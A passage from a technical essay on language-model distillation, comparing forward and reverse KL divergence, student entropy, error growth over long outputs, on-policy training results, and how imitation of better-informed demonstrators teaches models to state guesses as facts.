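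Their experiments with real models don't meet the proof's conditions. They distilled a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters into one of 120 million, and a LLaMA model of 6.7 billion into a TinyLLaMA of 1.1 billion. The scores below cover three sets of instructions and use ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer.

| Student and test set | Teacher | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
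|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Dolly | 26.98 | 23.46 | 22.62 |
| GPT-2, S-NI | 27.25 | 16.63 | 17.88 |
| GPT-2, UnNI | 31.61 | 19.27 | 19.35 |
| TinyLLaMA, Dolly | 26.73 | 22.24 | 23.95 |
| TinyLLaMA, S-NI | 32.75 | 28.07 | 28.90 |
| TinyLLaMA, UnNI | 34.61 | 26.93 | 27.89 |

Wu and colleagues describe the gap between the two directions as minor, and it is small compared with the gap between either student and its teacher. But students that far below their teachers have not reached q = p, so the shared optimum cannot explain their similar scores. ROUGE-L is also a poor measure of spread, since two students' answers can overlap equally with a reference answer even when one student's answers vary much more between attempts.

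More direct evidence in their favour comes from GPT-4, which they asked to rate the diversity of five answers to the same question on a ten-point scale. The TinyLLaMA students averaged 5.23 with forward KL and 5.30 with reverse KL, so reverse KL had not made the answers noticeably more alike.

The ICLR Blogposts experiment also found little difference. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 0.346 on ROUGE-L (here on a scale from 0 to 1) with forward KL and 0.341 with reverse KL. But in both runs, half of the loss was the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the data, which is itself forward KL, and fine-tuning alone also scored 0.341.

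### How shared weights run short

*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) works out how much capacity a next-token distribution uses. The paper studies the last layer of a language model, which multiplies an embedding (a list of numbers representing the context) by a weight matrix to get one score per token. In the paper's simplified version, each context has k equally likely next tokens, and all other tokens have probability zero.

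The matrix has to store the right scores for all contexts. Because the embeddings overlap, each context adds some noise to the scores of the others. With n contexts, k equally likely continuations per context, embeddings of width h and a vocabulary of d tokens, the variance of that noise is about nk/(hd). The matrix can recall a context only while the noise is smaller than the signal, so the number of contexts it can store is proportional to hd/k. A context with ten equally likely continuations therefore takes up about ten times as much capacity as a context with one.

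The embedding's width is a separate limit. It must be at least 2k numbers to represent every possible set of k-token distributions exactly, even if the rest of the network produces ideal embeddings. Spread-out distributions are also slower to learn. Early in training, predictions improve a tenth as fast for a context with ten equally likely continuations as for a context with one.

The theory covers only the last layer, but Zucchet and colleagues found the same patterns in whole language models trained on real text. The shortage of capacity is therefore worst where the demonstrator has many acceptable ways to continue, which is also where hedging and diversity matter. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* adds that forward KL requires the imitator to match the demonstrator's entire tail of unlikely tokens, which is especially hard for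 a small model.

### A small model with too many contexts

Zucchet and Linderman propose replacing the textbook example with one that keeps the shared weights. The student is a single softmax layer with 128-dimensional embeddings and a vocabulary of 64 tokens. Each context gets a fixed random embedding and a random teacher distribution. With the default 2,048 contexts, the student has about 8,200 weights to fit about 129,000 independent probabilities.

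The task gets harder as the number of contexts or the teacher's perplexity increases. Perplexity is the exponential of entropy and can be read as the effective number of tokens the teacher chooses between. Zucchet and Linderman varied the number of contexts from 192 to 67,584, trained each student for 40,000 steps, and compared its average entropy with the teacher's.

With few contexts, the student's entropy was almost identical to the teacher's under every divergence, as Wu and colleagues would predict. With more contexts, the result depended on the divergence. Forward KL always left the student with more entropy than the teacher. Reverse KL usually left it with less, but left it with more when there were too many contexts or the teacher's distribution was too spread out.

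### Why forward KL raises entropy

The result for forward KL follows from a short proof. Let z(j) be the student's score for token j, so that log q(j) = z(j) − log Z, where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Then in any context

cross-entropy = log Z − Σ p(j) z(j)

student's entropy = log Z − Σ q(j) z(j).

The two differ only in whether the teacher's or the student's probabilities average the scores. Now multiply every score in every context by 1 + ε. A small positive ε makes the student slightly more confident everywhere, and a negative one makes it less so. The cross-entropy changes at the rate

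Σ q(j) z(j) − Σ p(j) z(j).

Rescaling the last layer's weights has exactly this effect on the scores. At an optimum, no small change to the weights can lower the loss, so this rate must average to zero over the contexts. The student's average entropy therefore equals its average cross-entropy. The cross-entropy is the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL, which gives

average H(q) = average H(p) + average KL(p || q).

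The student's excess entropy measures exactly how much of the demonstrator's behaviour it failed to match, in nats. This also holds for the bell curves. The wide normal has an entropy of 2.57 nats and the two-peaked demonstrator has 2.11, and the difference of 0.46 is the forward KL in the table.

Zucchet and Linderman stress that the proof assumes little. The student need not be close to the teacher, and the training text can come from any source that stays fixed. But the equation holds on average over contexts, so a student can be overconfident in some contexts if it is underconfident in others. It holds in each context only if the student can rescale its scores there without affecting its scores in other contexts.

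The comparison is also with the teacher's entropy, not the student's initial entropy. A student that begins with nearly uniform guesses loses entropy during training with forward KL, but its entropy levels off above the teacher's.

### Why reverse KL can go either way

For reverse KL, the same rescaling argument gives a weaker result, which limits how much the student's log-probabilities vary over its own outputs compared with the teacher's. This variation is zero both for a student that always picks one token and for one that picks uniformly from the whole vocabulary, so the result does not determine whether entropy rises or falls.

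More can be learned by splitting reverse KL into two terms:

KL(q || p) = −Σ q(j) log p(j) − H(q).

The first term is smallest when the student puts all its probability on the teacher's most likely token. The second lowers the loss when the student spreads its probability more evenly. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) weights the first term by λ and the second by 1 − λ. If the student can represent any distribution, its best one is proportional to p raised to the power λ/(1 − λ).

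With equal weights the power is 1, and the student copies the teacher. If the teacher gives "tea" 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2, a λ of two thirds raises the student's probability of "tea" to 0.94, and a λ of one third lowers it to 0.67. Ordinary reverse KL becomes mode-seeking only when a limit on the student prevents it from copying the teacher.

Li and colleagues used the weight to train small students, setting λ at each position to 1 minus the teacher's entropy divided by its maximum. The student therefore imitates a sharpened teacher wherever that entropy is below half the maximum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, half the maximum is 5.4 nats, and the entropy at most positions in ordinary text is far lower. A 120-million-parameter GPT-2 student trained this way averaged 21.6 on ROUGE-L over five instruction-following tests, compared with 18.1 for plain reverse KL. At least by that measure,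 a student that cannot match its teacher may do better by concentrating its probability more than it would under plain reverse KL.

The two terms also explain why reverse KL stops reducing entropy on hard tasks. When the teacher is nearly uniform, log p(j) is almost the same for every token, so the first term barely depends on the student's distribution. The second term then dominates and increases the student's entropy.

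Zucchet and Linderman derive the size of this effect for a teacher close to uniform. In that limit, forward KL, reverse KL and the weighted Jensen-Shannon family all reduce to the same least-squares problem. The student reproduces only a fraction h/n of the teacher's departure from uniform, where h is the embedding width and n is the number of contexts. With a width of 128 and 2,048 contexts, that fraction is one sixteenth, so if the teacher's entropy is 0.16 nats below the maximum, the student's is only 0.01 nats below it.

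This rise may be rare in practice. Zucchet and Linderman saw no average increase in entropy from reverse KL when they distilled full language models. They expect entropy to rise in some contexts even when the average falls, most likely where the teacher is very uncertain or the student struggles most.

### A jump between the two directions

The weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence has a weight β that moves it from forward KL near 0 to reverse KL near 1. Zucchet and Linderman trained the small softmax model with 21 values of β to test whether adjusting β could produce any level of entropy between those two extremes. Early in training it could, and entropy fell smoothly as β rose. At convergence, entropy stayed above the teacher's over one range of β, then dropped abruptly below it as β rose further.

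The position of the drop depends on the task. Larger values of β raise entropy only when there are more contexts or the teacher is more spread out, and the boundary shifts gradually as the task gets harder. A developer who trains to convergence could therefore use the same β on two datasets and get a student that is more spread out than its teacher on one and less on the other. With a short training run, entropy changes more smoothly with β.

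The best reverse-KL fit of a single normal jumps in a similar way, moving from the middle to one side when the distance between the peaks increases slightly. No formula predicts where the drop will fall for the softmax model.

### Leakage in pretrained models

Pretraining uses forward KL on far more text than any model can reproduce exactly, so the entropy equation should apply to it. Nobody knows the true entropy of human text, but one form of the equation doesn't require it. In that form, a model's average entropy on its training data should equal its average loss on that data at convergence. Both can be computed by running the model on that data.

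Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers have released the training data, at four sizes from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They measured each model on the data it had last been trained on. The match was very close both after pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning, even though developers often stop pretraining before the loss has fully settled. It also held for the eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on samples from the beginning, middle and end of their training text.

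Fine-tuning broke the match on the pretraining data, as expected, since the model was no longer fitting that data. It also lowered entropy on both kinds of text, even though it uses forward KL. The fine-tuning examples are much less varied than web text, so the implicit teacher has lower entropy and the student's entropy falls too.

The equality gives the difference in excess entropy between two models, but not the amount in either one, because the loss is the sum of the forward KL and the unknown entropy of the text. The entropy of the text is the same for both models. If a small model's loss on some text is 0.3 nats higher than a large model's, the small model's entropy is also 0.3 nats higher, and all of that extra uncertainty comes from its failure to fit the text.

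Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models tend to leak probability onto continuations that the data would not contain, and do not tend to be overconfident about the likely ones. The measurements support the second claim, on average, more directly than the first, because entropy also rises when a model flattens an 80–20 split between two good tokens into 70–30, without giving anything to a bad one. But most of a vocabulary's tens of thousands of tokens are wrong in any given context, so some of the excess entropy very probably comes from probability leaked to them.

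Such leakage is hard to notice in the loss because forward KL penalises it so lightly. If one in twenty of the imitator's tokens is one the demonstrator would never produce, and the rest match the demonstrator's distribution exactly, the leakage adds only 0.05 nats to a total loss of two or three.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the leakage to the infinite penalty for omission, which forces a model to "fill in the gaps" between the sentences in its training data. The leakage also depends on the model's limited capacity. The model uses the same weights for many sentences, so a change that raises the probability of one also raises that of similar ones. A model with unlimited capacity could memorise the training sentences and give everything else a probability of zero.

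Much of this filling-in is desirable, since a model that could only repeat sentences from its training data would be of little use. But because the unseen sentences are absent from that data, the loss does not distinguish the ones the demonstrator could well have written from the ones it never would.

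## Errors that build up over a long output

A small error on each token can become a large one over a whole reply. If one in twenty of a model's tokens is something the demonstrator would never write, this adds only 0.05 nats per token to forward KL, but only 0.6% of 100-token replies will contain no such tokens. Forward KL over the whole reply grows in proportion to length, reaching 5.1 nats at 100 tokens, while the share of replies without such tokens shrinks exponentially.

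### Tokens and whole outputs

Because token probabilities multiply, the log-ratio log(p/q) for a whole output is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Averaging that sum over the demonstrator's outputs gives the chain rule for KL:

Let p be the demonstrator's distribution and q the model's. For whole outputs, KL(p || q) is the sum, over all positions, of the average KL(p || q) for the next token, where the average is over beginnings written by the demonstrator.

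Reverse KL follows the same rule, except that the imitator writes the beginnings of the outputs. Choosing a divergence between whole outputs therefore also determines whose beginnings to use, a choice that a loss defined token by token leaves open.

Suppose every output has two tokens. The demonstrator opens with A 99% of the time and with B 1% of the time, while the imitator opens with B 10% of the time. After A, the imitator copies the demonstrator exactly. After B, the demonstrator writes X 90% of the time and Y 10%, and the imitator has the two the wrong way round. The sums of the token divergences are:

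| Token divergence | Demonstrator writes the beginnings | Imitator writes the beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.089 | 0.247 |
| Reverse KL | 0.162 | 0.320 |

The forward KL between the two distributions over whole outputs is 0.089, and the reverse KL is 0.320. The other two numbers are usable training losses, but neither is a KL divergence between these distributions.

The gradients also differ. Fine-tuning on the demonstrator's text follows the exact gradient of the whole-output forward KL, because that text does not depend on the imitator's weights. With reverse KL, the imitator generates the text, so changing its first-token probabilities also changes which beginnings it continues from. In the example, the first token's loss alone gives a gradient of 0.22 on B's score, but the full gradient is 0.37 because B also leads to a bad second token.

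In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) follow the usual practice in on-policy distillation of treating the student's text as fixed, which leaves this effect out. They also tried adding the reverse KL of later tokens to the loss at each position, with several discount rates. None beat the plain token loss on a mathematics test, and some did much worse. They suspect that noise from hundreds of later tokens obscured the information about the current one.

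### When the imitator can copy the demonstrator

When a model learns from fixed demonstrations, one mistake can lead to others. A learner that errs with probability ε at each step may keep making mistakes for the rest of the episode after its first error, so the expected number of bad steps over H steps can approach εH²/2. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, that is 50 bad steps. DAgger collects the expert's choices in situations the learner reaches, which makes the expected number of bad steps grow in proportion to H instead of H² if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

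Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, start from a more favourable result by Foster, Block and Misra. Suppose a learner chooses among N candidate models, one of which is the demonstrator, by minimising the ordinary log loss on n of the demonstrator's outputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

squared Hellinger distance between whole outputs ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n.

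With a million candidates, 10,000 outputs and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0034, whether the outputs are ten tokens long or ten thousand. Longer outputs offer more chances to go wrong, but they also contain more evidence against a wrong candidate. The result assumes that the number of candidates, N, stays the same as outputs get longer, which is reasonable for a language model because it uses the same weights at every position.

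Hellinger distance is the measure here because it stays finite and limits the loss of quality. For any score between 0 and 1 given to a whole output, such as whether a proof is correct, the imitator's average can fall below the demonstrator's by at most the Hellinger distance, which is the square root of the quantity in the bound. Forward KL and chi-squared are less suitable because they can become infinite if the imitator never gives a reply that the demonstrator sometimes gives. If the demonstrator gives that reply once in 10,000 times and the imitator is otherwise accurate, the squared Hellinger distance is only about 0.0001.

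Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested the favourable case, where the student can represent the teacher, on real models. They improved a base model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the base model, so that student and teacher had the same architecture. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, fine-tuning on the teacher's text matched the teacher's accuracy. On-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster.

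Fine-tuning fell well short when the demonstrations came from outside the model family, for instance from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Fine-tuning can therefore fail when the student cannot copy the teacher. The comparison did not include on-policy distillation from those demonstrators, so it does not show whether on-policy training would have fixed the failure.

### When it cannot

Under misspecification, log-loss training can choose a bad model when a good one is available. Suppose the demonstrator writes one document in 1,000 in French and the rest in English. Imitator C copies the English exactly and writes in French as often as the demonstrator does, but its French is poor, and it loses an average of 2 nats per token on the demonstrator's French text. Imitator D copies the demonstrator perfectly in both languages half the time and writes gibberish the other half.

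| | Squared Hellinger distance | Forward KL, 100-token documents | Forward KL, 1,000-token documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator C | At most 0.002 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Imitator D | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Beyond about 350 tokens, D has a lower log loss than C, even though D writes gibberish half the time. The log loss penalizes C's weakness at every French token, so C's penalty grows with length. It penalizes D only once per document, for the probability D gives to gibberish. More data would not change this ranking, because these are the exact divergences, not estimates from a sample.

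Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for outputs of H tokens, log-loss training can select a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is of order ε²H, up to a constant maximum, even if another available model has a squared distance of only ε². They call the ratio between the two the approximation factor. For the log loss, this factor is roughly H log W if no model in the class ever gives a token less than 1/W of the demonstrator's probability, and it can be infinite if there is no such limit.

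A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities can remove the dependence on W by replacing q inside the logarithm with (1 − λ)q + λp, where λ is very small. The loss on any token is then at most log(1/λ). But the factor of H remains, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that changing the token loss cannot remove it. Their proof covers any method that chooses the distribution at each position using only the demonstrator's distributions up to that position and its own earlier choices. In the worst case, the error of such a method includes a factor of order H, even with unlimited data.

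That barrier may matter little in practice. In the construction behind it, the best model's squared Hellinger distance is 2^−H, which is about one in a million for a 20-token output. Multiplying that by a factor of order 20 still leaves a tiny error. The lower bound for the log loss is more worrying because it also applies to larger errors, as in the French example.

The ρ-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues adapt from statistics, avoids the factor of H. It compares every pair of candidates on whole outputs, replacing the logarithm of their probability ratio with a function that always lies between −1 and 1. This limits how much a single document can affect the comparison, however low a probability a candidate assigns it. In the example, C beats D by an average of 0.17 per document at any length. The method is impractical for large models because the learner must find the candidate that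 loses by the smallest margin to its strongest rival.

Rohatgi and colleagues also show, under an assumption from cryptography, that no fast algorithm can do dramatically better than next-token training, even for a simple class of models with fixed features. This result does not apply to distillation when the learner has access to the teacher's probabilities.

### Judging the result by forward KL

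In *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) argue that the factor of H comes from measuring with Hellinger distance. They measure both the trained model and the best available one by forward KL between whole outputs, which is what log-loss training minimises. The approximation factor is then 1 + ε, for any ε above zero, however long the output is.

The difference comes from the chain rule, which makes KL between whole outputs exactly equal to the sum of the token divergences. For squared Hellinger distance, the corresponding sum can be as much as H times the whole-output value, where H is the number of tokens in the output, so a method that works token by token loses information about the whole output.

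Output length, H, still affects the other part of the error, which comes from limited data. Xu and colleagues prove that this part must grow in proportion to H, so an output ten times as long needs about ten times as many examples for the same forward KL. They consider this the better part for H to affect, since a developer can collect more data but cannot easily make the model class richer. Their guarantee also requires a limit on log(p/q) for every token.

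The result is correct but does not solve the problem with log loss in the French example. With 1,000-token documents, D has the lower forward KL, so choosing it satisfies the guarantee. Xu and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to limit the loss in quality to at most √(KL/2). For C this gives a limit of 1, the largest loss possible, although its real loss is at most 0.001. The smallest forward KL that any available model reaches also tends to grow with length, so even a factor close to 1 can leave a large error.

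Hellinger distance can exaggerate the loss of quality too, because it counts differences in style as well as correctness. Zhang and colleagues used two years of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, to compare DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it. Based on answer length alone, the total variation distance between the two models was at least 30%, but their accuracy differed by only 5.5 percentage points.

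A small student can also perform poorly for reasons unrelated to length. Zhang and colleagues prove this for outputs that consist of a single choice. Suppose the teacher usually solves a type of problem by a compact route that the student cannot follow, and only once in 1,000 solutions takes a longer route that the student could follow. A student that learns only from the teacher's solutions needs thousands of them to see the longer route more than a few times. On-policy training can avoid this need, because the student tries the longer route itself and the teacher scores it. The benefit depends on whether the teacher's scores favour correct answers among those the student can produce. The same 1.5-billion-parameter student rose from 25.0% to 32.8% on the AIME problems with one 7-billion-parameter teacher, but only to 27.1% with another.

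### Reverse KL and the student's own text

Reverse KL allows a limited student to concentrate on what it can do, but finding the student with the lowest reverse KL is harder than it looks. In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) study four settings, which differ in whether the student or the teacher writes the text and in whether the teacher reveals its whole next-token distribution or only the probability of the token that was written.

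| Who writes the text | What the teacher reveals | Approximation factor | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Whole distribution | Order B | Order B |
| Teacher | Whole distribution | Order B | Order B |
| Teacher | Probability of the written token | Order B∞ | Order B∞ |
| Student | Probability of the written token | Not established | At least order B∞ × m/log m |

B limits how unevenly the reverse KL falls across the student's outputs. If K is the sum of the token divergences along one output, the average of K² must not exceed B times the average of K. B∞ is a stricter limit, under which no student may assign any output more than exp(B∞) times the probability the teacher assigns it. The number m is the smallest of the vocabulary size, the number of candidate students and exp(B∞).

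In the last setting, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could multiply the data required by a factor in the thousands. Text written by the teacher shows which tokens it gives high probability, but if the student writes the text and the teacher scores only the tokens written, the student may never learn that a token it did not try was better. This is a worst-case result, but it is a reason to use the teacher's whole distribution in on-policy distillation where memory allows.

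All of these guarantees depend on output length, even though H does not appear in the table. If a student can give each token up to twice the teacher's probability, B∞ can reach 693 for a 1,000-token output.

Liu, Wei and Zimmert also show how common on-policy losses can keep the worse of two students. Their construction has two equally common kinds of prompt, and only the first matters much. With one choice of its parameters, the teacher answers that kind by taking a shortcut 0.7% of the time. The good student takes it equally rarely but then does almost the opposite of what the teacher would do next. The bad student nearly always takes the shortcut and then copies the teacher exactly. The average reverse KLs, in nats, are:

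| | On the student's own text | On text the bad student wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Good student | 0.07 | 10.0 |
| Bad student | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The first column shows the true reverse KL, which is far lower for the good student. But if training begins with the bad student, nearly all the text for the first kind of prompt contains the shortcut. On that text the good student looks four times as bad as the bad one, so the method keeps the bad one and collects more of the same text. Only about one in 44,000 of the bad student's outputs would count against it. Switching to forward KL, a mixture of the two directions or a capped loss does not help, since the proof covers all of them.

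The remedy is to give each position less weight if the candidate would rarely have reached it, and to cap the total loss on any one output. The good student's mistake after the shortcut then counts for less than 1% of its capped value. Liu, Wei and Zimmert prove that this gives the best possible guarantee, but they have not tested it on a language model. Their example also allows only two fixed students, whereas a real network changes gradually and might learn both the teacher's opening and its behaviour after the shortcut, if it has the capacity.

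The forward KL guarantee of Xu and colleagues assumes a limit on p/q, so every candidate student must give reasonable probability to whatever the teacher writes. The reverse KL guarantees that use B∞ assume a limit on q/p instead, so the teacher must give reasonable probability to whatever any candidate student writes. Liu, Wei and Zimmert consider this second condition more natural for a small student, which may reproduce only part of the teacher's range. It is less natural for an untrained student that often writes things the teacher never would.

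### A demonstrator that makes mistakes

On-policy distillation often beats fine-tuning even when the student and teacher share an architecture, a result that misspecification cannot explain. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that the teacher is a noisy version of the demonstrator the developer wants to copy. In their model, the teacher follows the clean demonstrator at each token with probability 1 − η and otherwise samples from a distribution of errors.

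If the teacher's error rate per token, η, is 5%, only 0.6% of 100-token outputs and about one in 140 billion 500-token outputs are free of errors. Fixed demonstrations therefore almost never show how to continue a long output that has no errors so far. Sriraman and colleagues prove that learning from such demonstrations can require exponentially more examples as length grows, even when the learner knows the error rate and the distribution of errors. If the student instead writes the text and asks the noisy teacher for the next token at each position, the number of examples need only grow polynomially. This is because the student can reach late positions without the teacher's accumulated errors, and the teacher's next token there is still right most of the time.

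Their bound uses whichever of forward and reverse KL is smaller on the student's text, so in the theory the source of the text matters more than the direction. The two directions were less evenly matched in the experiments. Sriraman and colleagues distilled a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model into a 270-million-parameter one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With ordinary sampling from the teacher, on-policy training beat fine-tuning in both KL directions.

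Sriraman and colleagues then raised the teacher's sampling temperature, which flattens its probabilities, until it got every problem wrong. Students trained with fine-tuning or standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from this teacher. They also tried a variant in which the student always writes its most likely token during training, which made some progress with reverse KL but none with forward KL. But on a synthetic addition task with a noisy teacher, this variant reached perfect accuracy with both.

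### A collapse on long mathematical solutions

Liu, Lou and colleagues found the sharpest difference between forward and reverse KL on student-written text. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on its own solutions, with the 7-billion-parameter SkyWork-OR1-Math as its teacher, for 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. They tested it on AIME-24, the 30 problems from the 2024 competition. With forward KL, the student's text became much less probable under the teacher after about 50 steps, its entropy rose sharply, and its accuracy fell towards zero and stayed there.

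Reverse KL remained stable and raised accuracy from 24.2% to 45.8%. The weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence, with β = 0.2, reached 38.8%, but it scored slightly higher than reverse KL on the 2025 problems, at 34.2% against 33.8%.

Liu, Lou and colleagues attribute the collapse to forward KL, which trains the student to cover everything the teacher might write and so pushes the student's text further from the text the teacher was trained on. This is plausible for solutions thousands of tokens long, but forward KL does not always cause a collapse. It worked on student-written text for GSM8K, and Piskorz and colleagues found it stable on answers of about a hundred tokens. The evidence for the collapse also comes from one student at one learning rate, with no repeats under different random seeds. Reverse KL was also unstable when the same researchers distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-1.7B, where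 accuracy rose at first and then declined.

Even the student trained successfully with reverse KL lost accuracy when Liu, Lou and colleagues raised the maximum length of its training solutions from 9,000 to 39,000 tokens. Its score on AIME-24 fell from 45.8% to 43.3%. In a separate test, a 32-billion-parameter teacher completed solutions that the student had begun. Before on-policy distillation with reverse KL, a curve fitted to the teacher's accuracy fell from about 75% after short beginnings to 41% after very long ones. After distillation, it fell from 77% to 23%, so the training had made the student's long beginnings harder for the teacher to complete correctly.

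## Hedging when the demonstrator knows more than the imitator

Even a very large imitator cannot copy a demonstrator who acts on information the imitator lacks. Suppose someone with access to the town archive is asked when a bridge opened. They write "1893" and have no reason to write "I don't know". An imitator that has never seen any information about the bridge trains on the same answer.

By 2021, alignment researchers were arguing that behaviour cloning would therefore teach models to state guesses as facts. The argument has four premises:

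1. The demonstrator's behaviour depends on something the imitator cannot see, does not know or cannot work out.
2. Demonstrators express doubt, or ask a question, when they themselves lack information.
3. The training loss compares the imitator's behaviour with the demonstrator's, and takes no account of what the imitator knows.
4. When several situations look the same to the imitator, it does best by reproducing the mixture of things the demonstrator does across them.

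If all four hold, the imitator expresses doubt only as often as the demonstrator does. The rest of the time, it gives answers the demonstrator would give in other situations, with the same confidence. Drawing a reply from the mixture is equivalent to picking the missing fact at random from the plausible possibilities, then writing what the demonstrator would write after looking it up. Asked about the bridge, the imitator picks a year and writes the rest of its answer as if it had found that year in the archive.

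An imitator can lack the demonstrator's skill even when both see the same information. A demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so an imitator that copies this habit but is worse at arithmetic won't use one often enough. An imitator that knows more than its demonstrator will instead hedge too much and look up facts it already has, which wastes effort but is usually less dangerous. One model can make both errors in different subjects.

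John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument about fine-tuning in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder. If a model already knows that *Star Wars* is science fiction, fine-tuning on that answer teaches it to say what it knows. If it has never learned that the spin-off film about Han Solo is called *Solo*, fine-tuning on that correct answer teaches it to produce a title whether or not it knows one. The people who write the answers can't avoid this, because they don't know what the model knows. Schulman expected the same problem when another model writes the answers, and predicted that small models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's output would learn to hallucinate more.

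Schulman also thought that models can often tell whether they know the answer to a simple question, which matters for the fourth premise. Such a model may be unable to tell unfamiliar questions apart, but it can distinguish them from familiar ones, so it could learn to answer them with "I don't know". Ordinary fine-tuning data does not teach this, because the doubt in it reflects the writer's ignorance, not the model's. Schulman proposed fine-tuning on examples of admitted uncertainty to teach the wording, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to use it.

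### Two ways to average a demonstrator

The fourth premise is true of forward KL, but not of every divergence. Let c be the information that only the demonstrator has, and let p_c be the demonstrator's distribution given c. The imitator has to use a single distribution q for every c. Let p̄ be the average of the distributions p_c, weighted by how often each c occurs. Since log(p_c/q) = log(p_c/p̄) + log(p̄/q), averaging over c gives

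average KL(p_c || q) = average KL(p_c || p̄) + KL(p̄ || q).

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is zero when q = p̄, so the best imitator under forward KL is the arithmetic mean of the demonstrator's distributions. The remaining loss is the first term, which is the mutual information between c and the output. It measures how much the output reveals about c, and more capacity or training cannot reduce it.

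*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves this result and adds that p̄ has at least as much entropy as the demonstrator has on average. The extra entropy equals the remaining loss. The same equation holds for a student that lacks capacity, so extra entropy alone does not show whether a student lacks information or capacity.

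For reverse KL, the averaging acts on the logarithms of the demonstrator's probabilities:

average KL(q || p_c) = Σ q(x) log q(x) − Σ q(x) × average of log p_c(x).

The exponential of an average logarithm is a geometric mean. Let Z be the sum of these geometric means over all outputs, and let g be the distribution formed by dividing each mean by Z. The right-hand side is then KL(q || g) − log Z, so g is the best imitator under reverse KL, with a loss of −log Z. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive both results in *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*. The reverse KL result requires every p_c to give some probability to each output the imitator may use.

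If an output is likely in some situations and almost impossible in others, the arithmetic mean of its probabilities stays fairly high, but the geometric mean does not, because it multiplies the probabilities and one value near zero can pull the product down. Reverse KL therefore favors outputs that the demonstrator finds at least acceptable in every situation, even if they are never its first choice.

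An imitator can have a large remaining loss and still give correct answers. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of hidden information that decides only which of two equally good phrasings the demonstrator uses. The imitator cannot predict the phrasing, but its answer is just as good with either one.

*PAST* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, in which the student learns nothing from a perfect teacher. A reply is a string of bits and is correct only if all the bits are the same. The student starts by choosing every bit at random, so with ten bits it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher sees the student's whole reply in advance and recommends its last bit at every position. A teacher that wrote its own replies this way would always succeed. But given only the bits the student has written so far, the recommended bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The arithmetic mean of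 the recommendations is therefore 50–50, which is how the student already chooses, so forward KL leaves it unchanged.

Reverse KL would not help, because its loss is infinite when the teacher gives one bit zero probability. If the teacher gave that bit a small probability, the best student under reverse KL would match the geometric mean of the teacher's distributions, which is also 50–50. Having the teacher write the replies would help, because the first bit of each reply would then reveal all the others. A student fine-tuned on these replies would learn to pick a first bit at random and repeat it.

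### Ten questions that look alike

The difference between the two means can determine how often a model says "I don't know". The figures in this invented example are calculated from the definitions above. Suppose ten questions have ten different right answers, and the imitator cannot tell the questions apart. On each question, the demonstrator gives the right answer with probability 0.94, says "I don't know" with probability 0.05, and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the nine answers to the other questions.

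| | Right answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Imitator, forward KL | 9.5% | 5% | 85.5% |
| Imitator, Jensen-Shannon | 8.3% | 16.6% | 75.0% |
| Imitator, reverse KL | 3.0% | 69.6% | 27.3% |

Under forward KL, each answer gets the average of one probability of 0.94 and nine of about 0.0011, which is 0.095. The imitator therefore guesses 95% of the time and is right 9.5% of the time. Under reverse KL, the nine small probabilities reduce each answer's geometric mean to about 0.0022. The geometric mean for "I don't know" is 0.05, because it has that probability on every question. This is more than twice the total for all ten answers, so "I don't know" gets about 70% after dividing by Z.

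The imitators are equally informed, and each is right on one in ten of the questions it tries to answer, but they differ in how often they try. The reverse KL imitator's entropy is 1.31 nats, higher than the demonstrator's 0.28 but lower than the forward KL imitator's 2.39. Reverse KL's reputation for reducing spread comes from cases where the student lacks capacity, and it can mislead when the student lacks information.

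Now suppose the demonstrator says "I don't know" with probability only 0.0001 and gives the right answer with probability 0.9899, while the other nine answers still share 0.01. The reverse KL imitator now says "I don't know" only about 0.5% of the time and otherwise guesses, much as the forward KL imitator does. If the wrong answers still share 0.01, the demonstrator has to say "I don't know" about 2.2% of the time for the reverse KL imitator to say it half the time.

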